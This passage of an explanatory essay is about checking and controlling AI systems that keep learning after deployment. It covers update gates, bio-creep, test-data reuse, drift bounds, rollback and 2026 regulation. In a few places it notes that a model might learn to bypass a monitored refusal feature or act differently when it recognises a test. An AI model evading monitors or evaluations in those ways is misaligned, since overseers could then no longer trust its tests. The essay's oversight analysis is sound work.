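With a gate, the sepsis alert would still refit itself on Sunday night, but the old parameters would stay in use. A program would test both versions on held-out records, which neither had learned from, and compare how many sepsis cases each caught and how many false alarms each raised. If the new version did well enough, one ward would use it for a few weeks while the rest of the hospital kept the old one. Staff would watch the alerts and outcomes there. If nothing went wrong, every ward would get the new version. Otherwise, engineers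 would roll the ward back to the old one.

Comparing an updated sepsis alert with the old version takes more patients than most hospitals can supply. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of sepsis cases, and the hospital wants at most a 5% chance of approving an update that catches one percentage point fewer cases. An update as good as the old version then needs about 6,200 cases for an 80% chance of passing. A hospital with 20 cases a week would need about six years to collect them. If it can tolerate a loss of five points, it needs about 250 cases, which takes about 12 weeks. An alert that updates every week therefore can't be strictly tested on new cases each time. The hospital has to update less often, accept larger losses or reuse test records.

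A gate can also favour the wrong version when the alert has influenced the labels. In the earlier example, nurses who act on the alert lower the recorded sepsis rate from 50% to 20%. On those records, the mean squared error is 0.25 for an estimate of 50% and 0.16 for an estimate of 20%, so the update that switches the alert off passes. Comparing it with the original version would not help, because the same labels make the original look bad. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, raise this problem for a blood test that predicts cancer. The correct answer may never be measurable, because the test result changes what patients and doctors do.

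Releasing an update to a few users first can reveal many ordinary faults, but it also weakens the feedback loop that most needs testing. The bank whose predictions pushed up its own defaults had a loop gain of 1.2. If its new model sets interest rates for only 5% of borrowers, and the next version learns from everybody's loans, the gain falls to 0.06 and errors vanish almost at once.

### Many small losses

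Drug regulators sometimes approve a new drug because a trial shows that it is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug only with the last one approved, effectiveness can decline step by step, which statisticians call "bio-creep". With a margin of one percentage point, ten approvals can permit a loss of ten points. Software is more exposed to bio-creep than drugs are because new versions are much easier to produce.

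Judging a model on two measures makes the decline easier to miss. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, an update is acceptable if it is no more than five points worse on either sensitivity (finding true cases) or specificity (clearing healthy people), and better on at least one. A model with 77.5% sensitivity and 81.25% specificity could therefore replace one that scores 80% on both, and a third model that scores 78.75% on both could then replace the second. Both updates are acceptable, but the third model is worse than the first on both measures.

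Feng and colleagues built candidates on this pattern and proposed them one after another over 200 rounds. In another simulation, the candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end. Specificity was nearly the same.

| Rule for approving an update | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then fluctuate |
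|---|---|---|
| Never approve one | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each candidate with the last version let through about nine updates, and the system lost seven points. Comparing with the original version instead prevented nearly all of this loss. But in the second simulation, this method let the system lose much of what it had gained, because a version that had declined from its best performance could still beat the original. Comparing each candidate with every version approved so far worked well in both simulations.

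That rule tests a candidate against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure, so each comparison can use the full error allowance. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. With weekly updates, this still permits about 0.7 bad approvals a year. They acknowledge that no automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic rule used for updates in between.

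Their other simulations show that the strict rule can also delay good updates. When a model learned from a growing set of patients, its sensitivity eventually reached about 95% under the strict rule, compared with 57% for the locked version. But the delays lowered average sensitivity over the whole run to 83%, against 92% when every update went through. The locked version had learned from only 20 patients, so the example greatly exaggerates how much locking would hold back a well-trained model.

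The strict rule failed when conditions kept changing and different versions were best at different times. Candidates that were worse on average passed because they looked better at particular moments. Average sensitivity was 69%, compared with 71% for the locked model, and the gap was 14 points at the end of the run. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness, which arises because the guarantees hold only if every patient's data come from the same distribution. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions stays fairly constant before relying on their gate, which is an awkward condition for a system meant to adapt to change.

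### Using the same test records again

Testing every version on the same records avoids the wait for new cases. But the developer learns something about those records from each result, so later versions may fit them more closely without performing better on new patients.

In an extreme case, a developer submits 101 versions that guess "sepsis" or "no sepsis" at random for 1,000 test patients. The developer reverses the answers of every version that scores below 50%, then builds a final version that takes a majority vote. The final version will be right for about 60% of the test patients but only about 50% of other patients. A program that keeps whichever changes raise its test score does something similar.

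In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) protect the test records by telling the developer only whether a version passed. Even then, each new proposal can depend on all the earlier answers, so ten successive proposals could lead to any of 1,023 different tests. The simplest correction divides a 5% chance of error equally among these tests, which leaves about 0.005% for each. Few good updates could pass such a strict test with a realistic number of patients.

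In Feng and colleagues' alternative, when an update passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. A developer who expects every update to pass can put the whole 5% on the first test and carry it forward, but if one update fails, nothing is left for the remaining tests. The method can also make use of the similarity that successive versions usually have. In their experiments, it kept the rate of bad approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

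An old test set also describes past patients, and no statistical correction can fix that. If the hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, a version that has learned it correctly may fail the test because the test still uses the old definition.

### Limits on how far a system can move

An operator can also limit how much an update changes the system, whatever the update's test score. A limit on each update has the same flaw as comparison with the last version, because many small changes can add up. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative instead suggests "drift bounds", which require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

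The number of changed parameters is a poor measure of how far a system has moved from its tested version. GPT-6 Astra greatly changed a smaller model's maths score by editing a tiny fraction of its parameters. It seems better to give the tested and current versions the same cases and count how often their answers differ, although this won't detect changes outside those cases.

A contractive update rule offers a stronger guarantee, because any two copies of the system then move closer together at every update. One way to obtain such a rule is to pull each new state $G(z_t)$ part of the way back towards the tested version $z_0$:

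$$z_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,G(z_t) + \lambda z_0.$$

If the original loop gain is 1.1, a pull of $\lambda = 0.2$ reduces it to 0.88, so errors die out. The pull also resists correct changes. If a learner would normally close half the gap to the recorded sepsis rate each week, and the true rate rises from 10% to 16%, the same pull makes its estimate settle at 14%. The estimate permanently misses a third of the change, much as leakage in an adaptive controller erodes a correct setting.

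Some parts of a system need not learn. The sepsis alert could include a fixed rule that always calls a nurse when blood pressure drops below a certain level, whatever the learned score. NASA's controller for its Moon rocket similarly adds a small adaptive part to a fixed one. A fixed part guarantees a minimum response only for dangers its designers foresaw.

Separation is much harder in a language model because, as the Oxford Martin essay notes, the parameters that hold its safety training also change when it learns from use. The essay proposes models with a stable part for safety and an adaptable part for new knowledge, but says that nobody has fully developed this idea. It also proposes monitoring the model's internals. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates, perhaps before any change in behaviour was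 visible. However, current methods describe a fixed model and do not track its features as it learns. Even with better methods, a feature might remain while the rest of the model learned not to activate it.

### Testing where the updates lead

A system can pass a test today and still be changing for the worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time before it is released, by running many copies of it through a long period of simulated use. Evaluators would choose some of the inputs, simulated users would produce others by reacting to the system's answers, and the system itself could choose some, for example by deciding which tool to use. The evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals, test what each copy could do and how it tended to behave, and then let it continue.

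Loop gain would be easier to measure under this arrangement than on a hospital ward. Evaluators could put two slightly different copies of the system into identical simulated wards, with the same random events, and see whether the difference between the copies grew.

Developers could also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. If the forecasts became unreliable, a "circuit-breaker" would pause the learning or restore an earlier version. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest "gated adaptation", which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts can be trusted. In the earlier example, where an error starts at 0.1% and grows with a loop gain of 1.1, learning would have to stop for a new evaluation after 24 updates, just before the error passed 1%.

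A trial could easily miss rare outcomes. If one copy in 1,000 eventually becomes dangerous, a trial of 100 copies has a 90% chance of finding no dangerous ones. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 3,000 copies. If a product had a million users, each with a separately adapting copy, about 1,000 copies would become dangerous. The trial's results also depend on how realistically the simulated users react, and the system might behave differently if it recognised the test. The method is still a proposal. The closest working example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and others, which predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within one session.

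### What rollback cannot restore

Restoring old parameters is often easy, but it doesn't remove the system's influence on the data collected since. Suppose engineers return the sepsis alert to its first version, which estimates a 50% risk for patients with worrying readings. The hospital's records still include 20 weeks in which treatment lowered the recorded rate to 20%. If the next refit, on the following Sunday, uses those weeks together with 32 older ones, the estimate falls to 38%.

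To prevent this, the hospital needs to know which version was live when each record was made, and which warnings the staff acted on. The Oxford Martin essay recommends detailed logs of what a model has learned in use. Other systems may also have learned from the affected records, as in the simulation where a kidney model's warnings damaged a separate model for predicting death. The hospital would have to trace and correct those systems too.

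When errors grow slowly, engineers must also decide which version to restore. If the error in that example nears 1% before the hospital notices, and the hospital has kept only the previous ten weekly versions, the oldest of these already has an error of 0.38%. Ten weeks after the hospital restores it, the error is near 1% again. Even with the first version, the error would return to that level in 24 weeks unless engineers also changed the learning rule or the data.

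The world may also have changed since the earlier version was in use. A grid controller that was safe before solar panels arrived could be unstable on today's grid. Borrowers who defaulted because the bank raised their interest rates do not recover when the bank restores its old model. Developers can roll back a coding assistant within hours, but insecure code it wrote last month may already be running elsewhere. After an irreversible action, such as a missile launch, a rollback can only help prevent further mistakes.

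### The rules in 2026

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers of medical AI describe in advance what they might change and how they would keep the device safe. Once the FDA approved the description, manufacturers could make those changes without further permission. A small share of American AI devices now have "predetermined change control plans", which follow the same principle. Feng and colleagues noted that the 2019 proposal contained no specific design for the gate. A plan's protection against bio-creep depends on that design. The developers of Fibresolve, the lung-disease program, required their retrained version to meet the original's accuracy targets, a fixed reference. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one would allow the slow decline seen in the simulations.

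Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with feedback loops and Article 43 with changes that a developer has planned in advance, although the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Oxford Martin essay is therefore too sweeping in claiming that the Act, like the British approach and US executive orders, assumes a clear line between developing a system and deploying it.

On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks manage model risk. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new text as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The text itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no specific provision for models that update themselves. It calls for banks to monitor performance after release, and allows the timing of validation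 to depend on factors including the "frequency and scope of model changes". If performance departs meaningfully from what a bank expected, the bank would generally consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

The guidance also has two weaknesses for learning systems. First, it is not enforceable. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Second, one of its main checks compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and a bank can pass this check even when its own interest rates caused half of the defaults it predicted. However, the agencies tell banks to consider how models interact and rely on shared data, which testing one model at a time would miss.

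The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents, although it expects banks to decide on suitable controls for them. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this for leaving bankers to work out the risks themselves. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners whose title is the agency's term for AI.

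Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says that examiners may expect stronger controls where an AI system acts more independently, or where its actions have greater consequences and are harder to reverse. A simple program that can start payments may therefore count as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This also seems a sensible way to judge a learning system, because it focuses on the harm that could occur before anyone restores an earlier version. The framework creates no new requirements, but the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct important AI actions, and having procedures to suspend a system or reverse the harm.

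Liability law could put pressure on operators even where regulators do not. A column in Mint proposes that developers make safety training robust enough to survive later learning, and that whoever deploys a continuously learning model should then be strictly liable for the harm it does, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. This might matter because, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, tracing an injury to a fault in an AI system is difficult and expensive even for an expert with full access to its data and logs.

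Strict liability would still work better for sudden failures than for slow ones. If an alert's sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%, it misses 30 of every 100 sepsis patients instead of 20. The decline has harmed ten people, but none of the 30 can easily show that they are among the ten. The proposal also places the whole cost on the hospital, which may know much less than the developer about how the model learns.

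### Locked models, outdated models and slow change

Locking a model keeps it the same as the version that evaluators tested, but waiting for an update can also kill people. At Dhahran, corrected software for the Patriot battery arrived the day after the missile struck. Most of the locked models that Vela and colleagues simulated became less accurate with age, so a hospital that never updates its alert may be avoiding the harm a bad update could cause only to accept another that is harder to notice.

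Moderately frequent retraining can provide most of the benefit of updating. Suppose a locked model loses six points of accuracy a year at a steady rate, and each update fully restores it. On average, the model is three points below its best with yearly updates, 0.75 points below with quarterly updates and 0.06 points below with weekly updates. Moving from yearly to quarterly updates gains more than three times as much accuracy as moving from quarterly to weekly. The hospital also needs about a quarter to collect 250 sepsis cases for its gate, and a quarterly schedule gives a person time to examine the result.

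This argument supports periodic retraining for most clinical and credit models. It does not work where conditions change within minutes, as they can on a power grid or in a market, because careful review could not keep up. Fixed limits on what the system may do would have to provide much of the protection in those settings.

How would the American rules and the liability proposal deal with ten updates that each lose one point?

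| Arrangement | Would it catch the decline? |
|---|---|
| FDA-approved change plan | Yes, if the plan sets fixed targets or a fixed reference version, and tests enough patients |
| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Only if the bank has chosen a fixed performance limit and enforces it |
| OCC framework for examiners | Possibly, from a bank's monitoring and records, but it sets no requirement |
| Strict liability for deployers | Probably not until the harm was large |

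The bank guidance may have become slightly less suited to this in 2026. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that it no longer includes an expectation of annual review, although banks may still review their most important models annually. Even an annual review would check a model that learns weekly only once every 52 updates.

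A better check would be to keep a permanent copy of the first version running silently on the same patients. With 20 sepsis cases a week and the two versions disagreeing on about 10% of them, the hospital could measure the difference in sensitivity to within about three percentage points either way after half a year, enough to detect a five-point loss but not a one-point loss. It would also need some labels that the alert had not influenced, or the comparison could favour the worse version.
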